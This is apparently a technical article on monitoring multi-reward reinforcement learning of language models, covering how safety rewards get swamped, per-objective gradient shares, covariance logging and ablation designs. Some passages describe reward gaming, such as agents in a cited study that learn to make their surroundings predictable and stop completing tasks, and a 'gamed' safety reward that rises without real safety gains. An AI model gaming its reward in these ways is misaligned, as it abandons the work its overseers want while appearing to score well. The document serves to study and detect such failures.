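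If the model almost never breaks the rule even on prompts meant to provoke violations, the safety objective is saturated as far as those prompts can show. Passing a held-out evaluation with ordinary prompts is much weaker evidence. A model that breaks the rule 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-prompt test without a violation.

The mean also doesn't show how violations are distributed across prompts. If every rollout on one prompt in a hundred is a violation and no other rollout is, the mean is still 0.99, but the reward doesn't vary within any group. As Bay and Yearick point out, no group size can produce a signal on a prompt where the model always fails. This is another reason to count all-failing groups separately, since here they make up 1% of groups and are the only sign of the problem.

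### A length reward near its maximum

Viewed side by side, the correctness and length reward curves that Liu and colleagues published for a mathematics run clearly show the two objectives competing, which a mean can miss. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for 500 updates, with the same correctness reward and 4,000-token length reward as in their weight experiments. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 updates, while the correctness reward dipped.

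Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 updates, correctness under GRPO began to fall again and the longest response in each batch grew sharply, yet the mean length reward stayed near its maximum. Under GDPO, the longest responses kept getting shorter.

The mean didn't reveal this change partly because only a few responses were too long. Ten overlong responses in a thousand lower it only to 0.99. The reward was also all-or-nothing, so a response of 4,001 tokens and one of 8,000, the most that training allowed, both scored 0. A harmlessness reward of 0 or 1 likewise gives a minor lapse and a dangerous set of instructions the same score. A team can distinguish them by also logging a graded severity score for the worst responses. A high percentile of that score is steadier than the maximum, which depends on a single rollout.

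The difficulty of the held-out evaluation mattered too. On MATH, a relatively easy benchmark, 1.5% of the GRPO-trained model's responses exceeded the length limit, and accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 84.3% before training. On the harder AIME problems, 10.8% exceeded the limit, and accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1%. The GDPO-trained model's accuracy on AIME was 29.4%, and 6.5% of its responses were too long.

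The curves do not show why the GRPO run deteriorated. By update 400 the length reward hardly varied, so it was probably not swamping correctness then. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to instability caused by inaccurate advantages. A log of each reward's correlation with the advantage would have helped test that explanation.

### Tracking covariance during training

A reward's correlation with the advantage describes the update before clipping. Lu and Jiang measure what remains of the update after clipping. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Clipping drops a token from the update once $\rho$ has moved too far in the direction the advantage pushes it.

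Lu and Jiang multiply the advantage by $\rho$ for each token, set the result to zero where clipping applies, and average over the tokens of the rollout. This gives a clipped advantage $W_{i,j}$ for rollout $j$ on prompt $i$. They then compute its covariance with each reward within each group, and average over the $B$ prompts in the batch:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \operatorname{Cov}_j\big(r_{k,i,j},\, W_{i,j}\big) \qquad\qquad \bar c_k \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar c_k + \tau\, c_k$$

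The second formula is a running average that smooths out noise between batches. A smaller $\tau$ makes it steadier but slower to react. Clipping can remove safe rollouts from the update once they have become much more likely. The ordinary advantage may then still correlate well with harmlessness, even though most of the training signal for harmlessness is gone.

Their method of adjusting the weights, described earlier, uses this running average as follows:

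$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\, e^{\eta_w \max(0,\; c_k^* - \bar c_k)}$$

where $c_k^*$ is the target and $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weight can grow. A team that only wants a warning can log $\bar c_k$ and leave the weights alone. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of training, because it does not need a separate gradient for each objective.

A small example shows how the covariance can change sign while the rewards and weights stay fixed. Suppose the model gives three kinds of answer to a risky question:

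| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Total | Share at the start | Share after 77 updates | Share after 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused and unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 6% | 0% |
| Careful | 1 | 3 | 4 | 35% | 72% | 26% |
| Reckless | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

The shares follow from the idealised update described earlier, with a step size of 0.01. Only careful answers earn the safety reward, so its covariance with the total is the share of careful answers times the difference between 4 and the average total. At the start, the average total is 1.65 and the covariance is +0.82. At first, training replaces confused answers mostly with careful ones, so safety improves. The average total reaches 4 after about 77 updates. After that, careful answers score below average, so the covariance is negative and safety falls, eventually below its starting level. The average total rises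 throughout training.

A test run that ended after 50 updates would have shown a positive covariance and improving safety, so a team has to monitor the covariance for the whole run.

### Side effects that the logs miss

These statistics describe only the rewards in the sum, but changing one reward can also affect behaviour that has no reward of its own. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this "reward bias substitution", in which correcting one flaw in a reward pushes the model towards exploiting another.

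Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO. The reward was a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of response. Each run was repeated four times.

| Measure after training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
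| Average confidence stated for trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and there was no sign of harm on the multiple-choice test. But on open questions the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. Accuracy and confidence stayed close to their starting values in training without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The effect was clear only at the larger penalty, and its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy.

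The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty removed hedging, which tends to get lower scores from reward models, but they did not test whether their reward model gave confident answers higher scores.

All five figures from the start of this section could have looked like success for the length objective. To catch the side effect, the team would have needed a held-out evaluation of open-question accuracy, an objective that the run did not reward.

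The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably reveal such a side effect. In its simplified model, each response has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The covariance law is exact in this model, so with a KL coefficient of 1, the correction lowers the average of any feature by that feature's covariance with length in the starting model.

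The proof uses four starting models that differ only in these covariances:

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

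The fixed test set contains the same responses in all four cases, and the original and corrected rewards give them the same scores. Any statistic computed from those scores is therefore also the same, even if the team knows the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on how features covary in the starting model's responses, which are not in the test set. Confidence falls in this example, but it would rise if its covariance with length were negative.

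This limit applies to fixed responses, such as the pairs in a reward-model benchmark. Fixed prompts are fine if the trained model writes new responses to them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that one can tell the four outcomes apart by sampling from models trained with and without the correction and measuring both true quality and the other features that might shift. In practice this covers only the features a team thinks to measure, and the paper recommends including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a side effect. Twelve found that the trained model had improved but did not report enough about how other features changed.

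## Each reward's share of the gradient

A reward's correlation with the advantage shows which rollouts an update favours, but not how far those rollouts move the model. Suppose a reward for brevity and a reward for correctness vary equally on each of 100 prompts, and each produces a gradient of length 1 on every prompt. If the brevity gradients reinforce one another across prompts, as they probably did in the experiments with length rewards, their average can have a length of 1. If the correctness gradients point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 0.1 long. Brevity then makes up about 99% of the squared length of the update, even though both rewards can correlate equally with the advantage.

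Real rollouts also differ in how much their contributions to the gradient reinforce one another. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems and found that the models' internal states were far more alike across correct answers than across wrong ones. The wrong answers' contributions therefore partly cancelled out. A team has to measure the gradients directly to see such effects.

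### One gradient per objective

The policy gradient is linear in the rewards. For the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, show that the gradient of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their separate gradients. GRPO complicates this by dividing by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on all the rewards together. But once a group has its scores, that standard deviation is just a number, and a team can hold it fixed while splitting the advantage into parts:

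$$a_{k,j} = \frac{w_k\,\big(r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})\big)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} \qquad\qquad \sum_k a_{k,j} = A_j$$

Here $a_{k,j}$ is the part of rollout $j$'s advantage that comes from objective $k$. Running GRPO separately on each reward would not give these parts, because that would normalise each reward on its own and hide the differences in their spread.

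The measurement takes five steps:

1. Sample a batch of rollouts from the current model, as in training, and score each one on every reward.
2. Compute the total rewards and, for each group, their mean and standard deviation.
3. Split every rollout's advantage into one part per objective.
4. For each objective, run a backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) with that part in place of the advantage. Add up the results over the whole batch without updating the model.
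5. Check that the gradients of all the objectives add up to the gradient of an ordinary training step.

The rollouts and scores are the same for every objective, so the extra computation is mainly in the backward passes. Training programs often process a batch in pieces, and the team should finish adding up each gradient before comparing it with the others. Otherwise the comparison will miss how prompts in different pieces reinforce one another. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two gradients only after accumulating both over the whole mini-batch, because its correction would usually give a different update if applied piece by piece.

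The same procedure works when each objective has its own prompts. An objective's gradient is then the average gradient from its prompts, multiplied by their share of the batch. The coupling in the honesty experiments was a related comparison between two classes of prompt.

### The share and its sign

Let $g_k$ be the gradient of objective $k$, including its weight, and let $g$ be their sum. The share of objective $k$ is

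$$s_k = \frac{\langle g_k,\, g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

where $\langle g_k, g\rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. The shares sum to 1, but a single share can be negative or greater than 1.

If the optimiser takes a small step straight along $g$, the inner product is the expected change in objective $k$'s weighted reward per unit of step size. The share is the fraction of the expected rise in total reward that comes from that objective. A negative share means the step should make the objective worse. In GRPO, these predictions apply to a weighted average over prompts, because dividing by the standard deviation makes some groups count more than others.

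A model with two parameters might have a helpfulness gradient of (3, 0) and a safety gradient of (−0.2, 0.6). The safety gradient has a length of 0.63, which is 21% of the length of the helpfulness gradient. The total gradient is (2.8, 0.6), with a squared length of 8.2. The inner product of the safety gradient with the total gradient is $-0.2 \times 2.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = -0.2$. Safety's share is therefore $-0.2 / 8.2$, or about −2%, which means that a small step along the total gradient makes the model less safe.

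| Safety weight multiplied by | Length of safety gradient relative to helpfulness | Safety's share | Helpfulness's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −2% | 102% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 42% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 63% | 20% | 80% |

The inner product has two parts. The squared length of the safety gradient, 0.4, pushes safety up, and the inner product of the safety and helpfulness gradients, −0.6, pushes it down. Multiplying the safety weight by $m$ multiplies the first part by $m^2$ and the second by $m$, so safety improves once $m$ exceeds 1.5.

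The two gradients conflict in every row of the table, with a cosine similarity of −0.32. Yu and colleagues point out that a positive weight changes the size of a conflict but never its sign. A team that logs only the cosine could not distinguish the first row, where safety gets worse, from the last, where it clearly improves.

### Measuring the influence of reward components

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) presents an earlier measure, developed for simulated robots and spacecraft. The agents learn a separate value function for each reward component to predict how much of that component will follow from an action. The paper defines a component's influence as how much a step of policy improvement would change if the component were removed.

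Because the component values add up, this difference equals the length of the component's own gradient with respect to the action. This length is never negative, so it cannot show whether the agent is getting better or worse at an objective. In the example above, it would assign 17% of the influence to safety, even though the step harms safety. The measure does show when a large reward has little effect. In one illustration, a component contributes a large reward but has low influence because the agent receives almost the same amount whatever it does.

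The researchers used the measure to diagnose problems in training a two-legged robot to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. When the researchers started the penalty's weight near zero and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made more forward progress early in training. The comparison covered ten trials and changed only the weight schedule, so it is good evidence that the measure had identified a real problem.

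The method needs a value function that can score alternative actions. GRPO has none, so a team using it has to work with gradients of the model's parameters.

### Sampling noise

A reward can get a positive share by chance alone. Suppose a broken scorer assigns scores by coin flip. Its contribution averages out to about zero over many batches, but in any one batch it is a random vector with a positive squared length. The total gradient includes that vector, so the reward seems to contribute to the total.

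Splitting the batch removes this effect. The team divides the prompts at random into halves $A$ and $B$, computes all the gradients on each half, and takes inner products only between halves:

$$s_k = \frac{\langle g_k^A,\, g^B\rangle + \langle g_k^B,\, g^A\rangle}{2\,\langle g^A,\, g^B\rangle}$$

These shares still sum to 1. Suppose the safety gradient has a true squared length of 1 and noise adds another 1, while the coin-flip reward adds 8, all of it from noise. If the noise in the two rewards is unrelated, measuring on a single batch gives safety a share of about 20% and the coin-flip reward 80%. If we instead average the numerator and denominator separately across many split batches, the shares approach 100% and 0%. If the denominator is close to zero or changes sign from batch to batch, the batches are too small for the shares to be meaningful.

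The single-batch figure accurately shows what moved the parameters, including the noise that makes up most of that update. The split-batch figure shows what will carry over to new rollouts. A large gap between the two points to noisy scoring rather than a real preference for the other objective.

Splitting the batch can also help correct cosine similarities that noise has pulled towards zero, as may have happened in the earlier experiments on interference. Suppose the safety gradients from the two halves have a similarity of 0.04, the helpfulness gradients have a similarity of 0.09, and the safety gradient from one half has a similarity of −0.03 with the helpfulness gradient from the other. Dividing −0.03 by $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.09} = 0.06$ corrects for the noise and gives −0.5, a strong conflict that the uncorrected figure makes look negligible.

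Small values are also common because models have so many parameters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. Over all parameters, the similarities were about 0.006 even where correlations were significant. In one test, the similarities were about four times as high when measured over just the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most. The correlations stayed similar, so the restricted measure was easier to read but not clearly more informative.

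### Clipping, Adam and the KL penalty

Clipping has no effect in the first update after sampling because the model's probabilities have not yet changed. In later updates on the same rollouts, whether clipping drops a token depends on the sign of the total advantage. The team should record which tokens the real update drops and leave out the same ones when computing each objective's gradient. If it clipped each objective separately, different tokens would drop out and the gradients would no longer sum to the real update's gradient.

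The Adam optimiser is a bigger problem because it does not step straight along the gradient. Yu and colleagues note that limiting the gradient's overall length only rescales it, whereas the momentum, adaptive scaling and weight decay in AdamW, a common version of Adam, can change its direction. Adam's first update moves every parameter by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the two-parameter example, the step is then proportional to (1, 1) instead of (2.8, 0.6). Its inner product with the safety gradient is $-0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4$, so safety improves.

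To allow for this, the team can replace $g$ in the inner products with the actual change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$:

$$s_k = \frac{\langle g_k,\, \Delta\theta\rangle}{\langle g,\, \Delta\theta\rangle}$$

In the example, safety's share becomes 12%. With momentum, $\Delta\theta$ also includes the effects of earlier batches, so this version measures how much the step improves each reward, not which of the current rewards caused the step.

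The KL penalty is also an objective, though it is often missing from the list of rewards. When it is part of the loss, as in GRPO, it has its own gradient, and the check in the fifth step fails until the team includes it. Wang and colleagues leave the penalty out of their analysis of multiple rewards. Lu and colleagues removed it from training and set the clipping limit so high that clipping practically never occurred, to keep the gradient linear. A team that only wants to measure shares can keep both the penalty and clipping. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start of training, since the model still matches the reference. Later it usually opposes the rewards' gradient, which makes the penalty's share negative. If that share is −20%, the rewards' shares sum to 120%.

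### The cost for large models

Storing a full gradient for each of $m$ objectives takes $m$ times the memory of one gradient, or about 14 gigabytes per objective for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last layer of the model to save memory. Lu and colleagues use only the middle layers to save computation.

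Measuring only part of the model can completely change each reward's share. If a team measured only the second parameter in the example, safety's share would be 100%, because helpfulness has no gradient there. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore measures conflict separately for each attention head, a component that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Its conflict score, $(1 - \cos)/2$, is 0 when the safety and general-ability gradients point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Measuring only a sample of layers could easily miss a conflict confined to a few heads.

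A team can compute the total gradient first, then compute each objective's gradient in turn, record its inner product with the total and discard it. This keeps at most two gradients in memory, however many objectives there are. Since the measurement is only for monitoring, it can run once every 50 or 100 updates.

There is an even cheaper estimate that needs no extra backward passes. The team measures how much the log-probability of each rollout changes when the model is updated, using the same weighting of tokens as the loss. If $d_j$ is the change for rollout $j$, then for a small update

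$$s_k \approx \frac{\sum_j a_{k,j}\, d_j}{\sum_j A_j\, d_j}$$

with the sums running over all groups. The estimate reflects what the optimiser actually did, including clipping and momentum, and it covers every parameter. If the team uses rollouts that were not in the update, it also avoids the noise problem. It leaves out the KL penalty's own gradient, however, and a single update may change the probabilities so little that rounding errors hide the effect. In that case the team can compare checkpoints several updates apart.

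### Using gradient sizes to balance objectives

The basic ideas come from two earlier methods for training one network on several tasks, GradNorm and PCGrad. GradNorm also appeared in the interference experiments. PCGrad finds pairs of gradients with a negative inner product and removes from each the part that opposes the other.

Li and colleagues used gradient sizes to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from MGDA, a method that chooses positive weights to make the combined gradient as short as possible. A step along this gradient improves every objective at the same rate, but the objective with the smallest gradient largely determines the direction. In the two-parameter example, MGDA would give safety 91% of the weight. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length before combining them. Helpfulness in the example would then improve 4.7 times as fast as safety,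 because its gradient is 4.7 times as long.

They trained Mistral-7B on two datasets. The table shows the results on one of them.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

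MGDA and GAPO scale the gradients differently, so the comparison suggests that scaling matters for safety. The comparison does not measure how much of each update came from the harmlessness reward.

Li and colleagues regard a large gradient as a sign that an objective still needs improvement. That can be wrong for a safety objective, because its gradient also nearly vanishes when almost every rollout breaks the rule. GAPO would then divide by a number close to zero and amplify the remaining noise.

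Lu and colleagues adjust the weights with a quantity very close to the share. They take the inner product of each objective's unweighted gradient with the sum of all the unweighted gradients, and raise the weights of objectives with large inner products. In the two-parameter example, the inner product is 8.4 for helpfulness and −0.2 for safety, so this method would worsen the swamping by giving still more weight to helpfulness and less to safety. The method is designed to favor objectives that help the others, so it suits rewards that support one another better than it suits a safety reward that conflicts with helpfulness.

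In their experiments on mathematics problems, the weight on conciseness fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, mostly in favour of accuracy. Once again, the lower weight did not lead to a worse result on that objective. With GRPO, the checkpoints with the best trade-offs averaged 650 tokens per response, compared with 861 under equal fixed weights, at about the same accuracy.

### When one dimension silences the others

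Shares can look balanced while learning comes to a halt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, describe this in image generators that learn from pairs of better and worse images. Each pair has several dimensions, such as beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. The training loss adds them up into a single score $z$, and its gradient is proportional to

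$$\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big) \sum_i w_i\, h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the gradient for dimension $i$. The paper derives two ways in which easy dimensions can suppress hard ones. An easy dimension may have such a large gradient that it dominates the sum, which would show up in the shares. It may also make the model so confident about the pair that the factor in front approaches zero. At $z = 0$ this factor is 0.5, but if the easy dimension raises $z$ to 4, it drops to 0.018, and the hard dimension learns about 28 times more slowly from that pair.

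The second effect multiplies all the gradients for a pair by the same factor, so it doesn't change their shares. A team should therefore also log the length of the total gradient. Jang and colleagues address both effects by randomly leaving out dimensions during training. Their analysis concerns a preference loss, and the confidence effect does not carry over directly to GRPO.

### Counting conflicts

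Several studies count how often two gradients point in opposing directions. Yu and colleagues trained an agent to shop on a simulated website, using both a task reward and distillation, in which the agent imitates a teacher's word probabilities. The cosine between the two gradients was negative in 48.2% of the records from one run.

Two unrelated random vectors have a negative cosine half the time, so a count close to half does not show that two objectives conflict. In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on a single reward and compared the gradients from different prompts in the same batch. Even with only one reward, 262 of the 563 pairs (46.5%) had a negative cosine. However, batches with more conflict tended to produce less effective updates in their experiment.

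The strength of the conflicts matters more than their number. In the shopping run, Yu and colleagues calculated that conflicting distillation gradients reduced the expected progress on the task reward. Their remedy keeps one gradient intact and removes the part of the other that opposes it. If the safety gradient were the one kept intact in the two-parameter example, the helpfulness gradient would change from (3, 0) to (2.7, 0.9), and safety would improve as fast as if it were the only objective. Across three training methods and two benchmarks, the remedy raised success rates in five of six comparisons, by 1.5 to 15.9 percentage points. Each run used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

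Two studies directly compare the gradients of safety and a user's task during supervised fine-tuning. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, found that the gradients conflicted in a large fraction of steps when they fine-tuned a Llama model to classify the sentiment of sentences. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the similarity between the gradients stayed below zero throughout training when a quarter of the user's data was harmful. Consistently negative similarity is much stronger evidence of conflict than negative similarity in about half of steps, because noise would produce both signs. But harmful training data conflicts with safety by design, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary helpfulness rewards.

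### Why summaries turn neutral

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, used gradients to explain why models trained to summarise with PPO produced much less emotional text. Sentiment varied 30% to 40% less than before reinforcement learning. The researchers split the gradient into parts for the reward, the KL penalty and clipping, and measured how each part affected emotionally charged words.

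| Part of the training objective | Effect in favour of emotional words | Effect against them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The table does not support their conclusion that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the pressure against emotional words. Each row sums to 1, so 0.82 is the fraction of the penalty's own effect that is negative, not its share of the pressure from all three. If the reward model's overall effect were ten times the penalty's, the penalty would account for only about 12% of the combined negative effect of the two. A fair comparison requires the same denominator for all the parts, which the gradient share uses.

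Changing the penalty gives better evidence that it matters. When the researchers raised its coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2, the variation in sentiment fell from 0.184 to 0.121 and 0.073. Relaxing the penalty for emotional words reduced the loss of variation by about a fifth. These results are puzzling because the penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, where the variation was 0.210, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more variation.

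### Looking inside a merged reward model

If a single reward model scores helpfulness and harmlessness together, there are no separate rewards from which to compute gradients. One substitute is to estimate how much each feature of a response adds to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, do this with a regression:

$$r = \alpha + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_\tau + \varepsilon$$

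Here $t_\tau$ is 1 if a text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points the feature adds to the score, $\alpha$ is a constant for each prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features do not explain. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, in Anthropic's comparison data. After an open reward model learned from those comparisons, its coefficient $\beta_\tau$ rose from −0.85 to 2.09 for harmlessness and fell from 1.40 to 0.81 for eloquence.

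Like an assigned weight, a coefficient has to be multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature across rollouts. If 1% of rollouts are harmful and half are eloquent, harmlessness contributes a standard deviation of $2.09 \times 0.1 = 0.21$ and eloquence $0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.41$. Eloquence would then count about twice as much in training. A team should therefore label its own model's rollouts to measure this variation. It can also treat each term $\beta_\tau t_\tau$, and $\varepsilon$, as a separate reward and compute gradient shares as before. If $\varepsilon$ has the largest share, the chosen features do not explain what the policy is learning from the reward model.

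The labels are another source of error. In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model scored the response that people had rejected higher than the one they chose. For the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human choice only 34% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may come from ambiguous or mistaken human judgements, and others from flaws that the two models share.

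The other substitute is a reward model with a separate labelled output, or head, for each quality. ArmoRM, an open reward model, has 19 heads with names such as safety, honesty and verbosity. A small network uses the prompt to set each head's weight in the final score. These weights are constant within a group, so the gradient procedure can treat them as assigned weights. The results depend on how accurately the labels describe what the heads measure.

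*Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether each head could pick the response that people preferred. A head passed if it chose correctly at least 65% of the time and by a clear enough margin. The post is a weak source because the forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, but the author shared the code.

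| Test data | Heads that passed | Accuracy of the safety head |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparison data | 1 of 19 | 52% |
| RewardBench, with pairs built to test specific abilities | 17 of 19 | 85% |
| HelpSteer2, with separate human ratings for five qualities | 18 of 19 | Not given |

The heads seem to have learned something related to their labels, but whether a head passes depends heavily on the test. The result on Anthropic's data is hard to interpret because the author used the first 800 pairs and pooled helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

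The heads also overlap. Safety and honesty scores had a correlation of 0.86, so raising the weight on one would largely reward the other too. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head scored the more helpful response higher 71% of the time, and the helpfulness head did so 67% of the time. The gap between the two heads is small enough to be chance, but the 71% shows that a safety head can respond to helpfulness. A large gradient share for such a head could therefore come from more helpful answers, with no change in safety. To check, a team can collect pairs of its own model's rollouts that are equally helpful but differ in safety, and see whether the safety head scores the safer one higher.

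## Removing, reweighting and rescaling a reward

Logs and gradient shares from a single run can show that a safety reward had little correlation with the advantage, but not how safe the model would have become without that reward. To find that out, a team has to train again with the reward changed, which makes interventions the strongest test of influence. If removing the safety reward leaves the score on a held-out safety evaluation unchanged, the reward had no effect that the evaluation could detect. If scaling the reward up then makes the model safer, other rewards had swamped it.

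A team needs both results, because removal alone can look the same in different conditions:

| Condition | Held-out safety after removing the reward | Held-out safety after raising its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Swamped | Barely changes | Improves |
| Saturated | Stays good, or falls if other rewards push against it | Stays good |
| Reversed | Falls faster, if the reward had been slowing the decline | Falls more slowly, or starts to improve |
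| Gamed | Barely changes, or improves | Does not improve, although the reward rises |
| None of the four: reward never earned | Does not change | Does not change |

Removing the safety reward can also leave safety unchanged because a second reward reinforces the same behaviour. This would happen if a helpfulness reward model already gave dangerous answers low scores.

### When changing a weight has no effect

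In a plain sum, tripling a reward has the same effect as tripling its weight. When each reward is normalised separately, a weight applied before normalisation has no effect. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained models on lists of yes-or-no criteria, with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion and as little as 0.3 for an optional one. They multiplied each score by its weight before normalising it, so the normalisation cancelled the weights. A team that tested a reward's influence by changing such a weight would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that the reward had no influence.

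GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide a reward's influence in a similar way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Agents earned 10 points for completing a task, and at most 0.1 points per episode for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Even so, they learned to make their surroundings predictable and stopped completing tasks. The success rate ended at 1% or less with a coefficient of 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01 on the prediction reward.

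When every attempt at a task fails, the 10-point reward does not vary, and the division scales up the tiny differences in the prediction reward to full size. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. The prediction reward had therefore taken over training, even though the result was flat across a tenfold range of weights. A range of weights should therefore always include zero, and the team should log each reward's correlation with the advantage in every run.

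### Setting up the runs

All the runs should start from the same checkpoint, saved before the damage, and use the same prompts and number of updates. In Wang's experiments, withdrawing the prediction reward early enough prevented the collapse, but nothing Wang tried rescued an agent that had already collapsed. A team that started its ablation from such an agent might conclude that the prediction reward was harmless.

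Testing the safety reward at 0, ⅓, 1, 3 and 10 times its current weight covers a wide range. If the reward is swamped, safety on held-out prompts should hardly differ between the lowest weights and then rise at the higher ones. Testing only the tenfold weight could miss this pattern, because the model might start refusing everything. The team should therefore also measure helpfulness on held-out prompts.

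The evaluation has to be large enough to detect rare violations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 2% to 1%, a team needs about 2,300 prompts per run, even if there is no random variation between training runs. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation that ranked models differently after the author expanded it from 36 examples to 500.

Training runs differ by chance, so each setting needs several random seeds. Wang also tried the prediction task as an auxiliary loss, a separate training target that does not pass through the reward. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three seeds collapsed and the third gave the best result of any run that used real predictions, so a single run could have suggested either that the method fails or that it works well.

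It also helps to write down the expected results first, as Wang did for 74 experimental settings. Removing six rewards in turn and checking three measures gives 18 comparisons, and about one will pass a 5% significance test by chance.

### A control with the information removed

Removing a reward takes away its information and also changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With two uncorrelated rewards of equal spread, removing one raises the other's correlation with the advantage from 0.71 to 1. If the remaining reward is for helpfulness, helpfulness may improve faster simply because its updates are larger.

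A shuffled reward separates these effects. The team scores every rollout for safety as usual, then deals the scores out at random within each group. The mean, the standard deviation and the number of groups without variation all stay the same, but the scores no longer depend on what the model wrote. Comparing the ordinary run with the shuffled one shows what the information in the reward contributes. Comparing the shuffled run with the one that has no safety reward shows the effect of the noise and the different update sizes. (If safety correlates with other rewards, shuffling also changes the standard deviation of the total. In the earlier example with a correlation of −0.3, it would rise from 4.80 to 5.10.)

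*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect no learning from shuffled scores. It analyses GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes, using the index

$$J = 1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}$$

where $\delta_{FP}$ is the share of bad responses that the grader passes and $\delta_{FN}$ is the share of good responses that it fails. Learning goes in the right direction if $J$ is positive and in the wrong direction if it is negative. For random scores $J$ is zero, and the expected gradient vanishes.

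The lottery in the honesty experiments was a control of this kind. Wang's auxiliary loss shows how a result can be misread without one. With a 4-billion-parameter model and one seed, agents trained to predict real observations completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with 48.6% for a control that used the same amount of computation but had no prediction target. Agents trained to predict shuffled observations or random text averaged 78.8%, and a second seed gave the same order, so the 20-point gain came from the extra training pass and not from the content of the predictions.

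### Starting from the full mixture

Developers often test a new reward by adding it to their existing one. This can miss a problem that appears only when several additions come together. As an illustration, take a primary reward with a standard deviation of 1 and additional rewards with a standard deviation of 0.6 each, all uncorrelated with the primary one. The primary reward's correlation with the total is then

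$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \operatorname{Var}(\text{sum of the additional rewards})}}$$

| Additional rewards | Variance they add | Primary reward's correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Three, uncorrelated | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| Three, with correlations of 0.5 between them | 2.16 | 0.56 |

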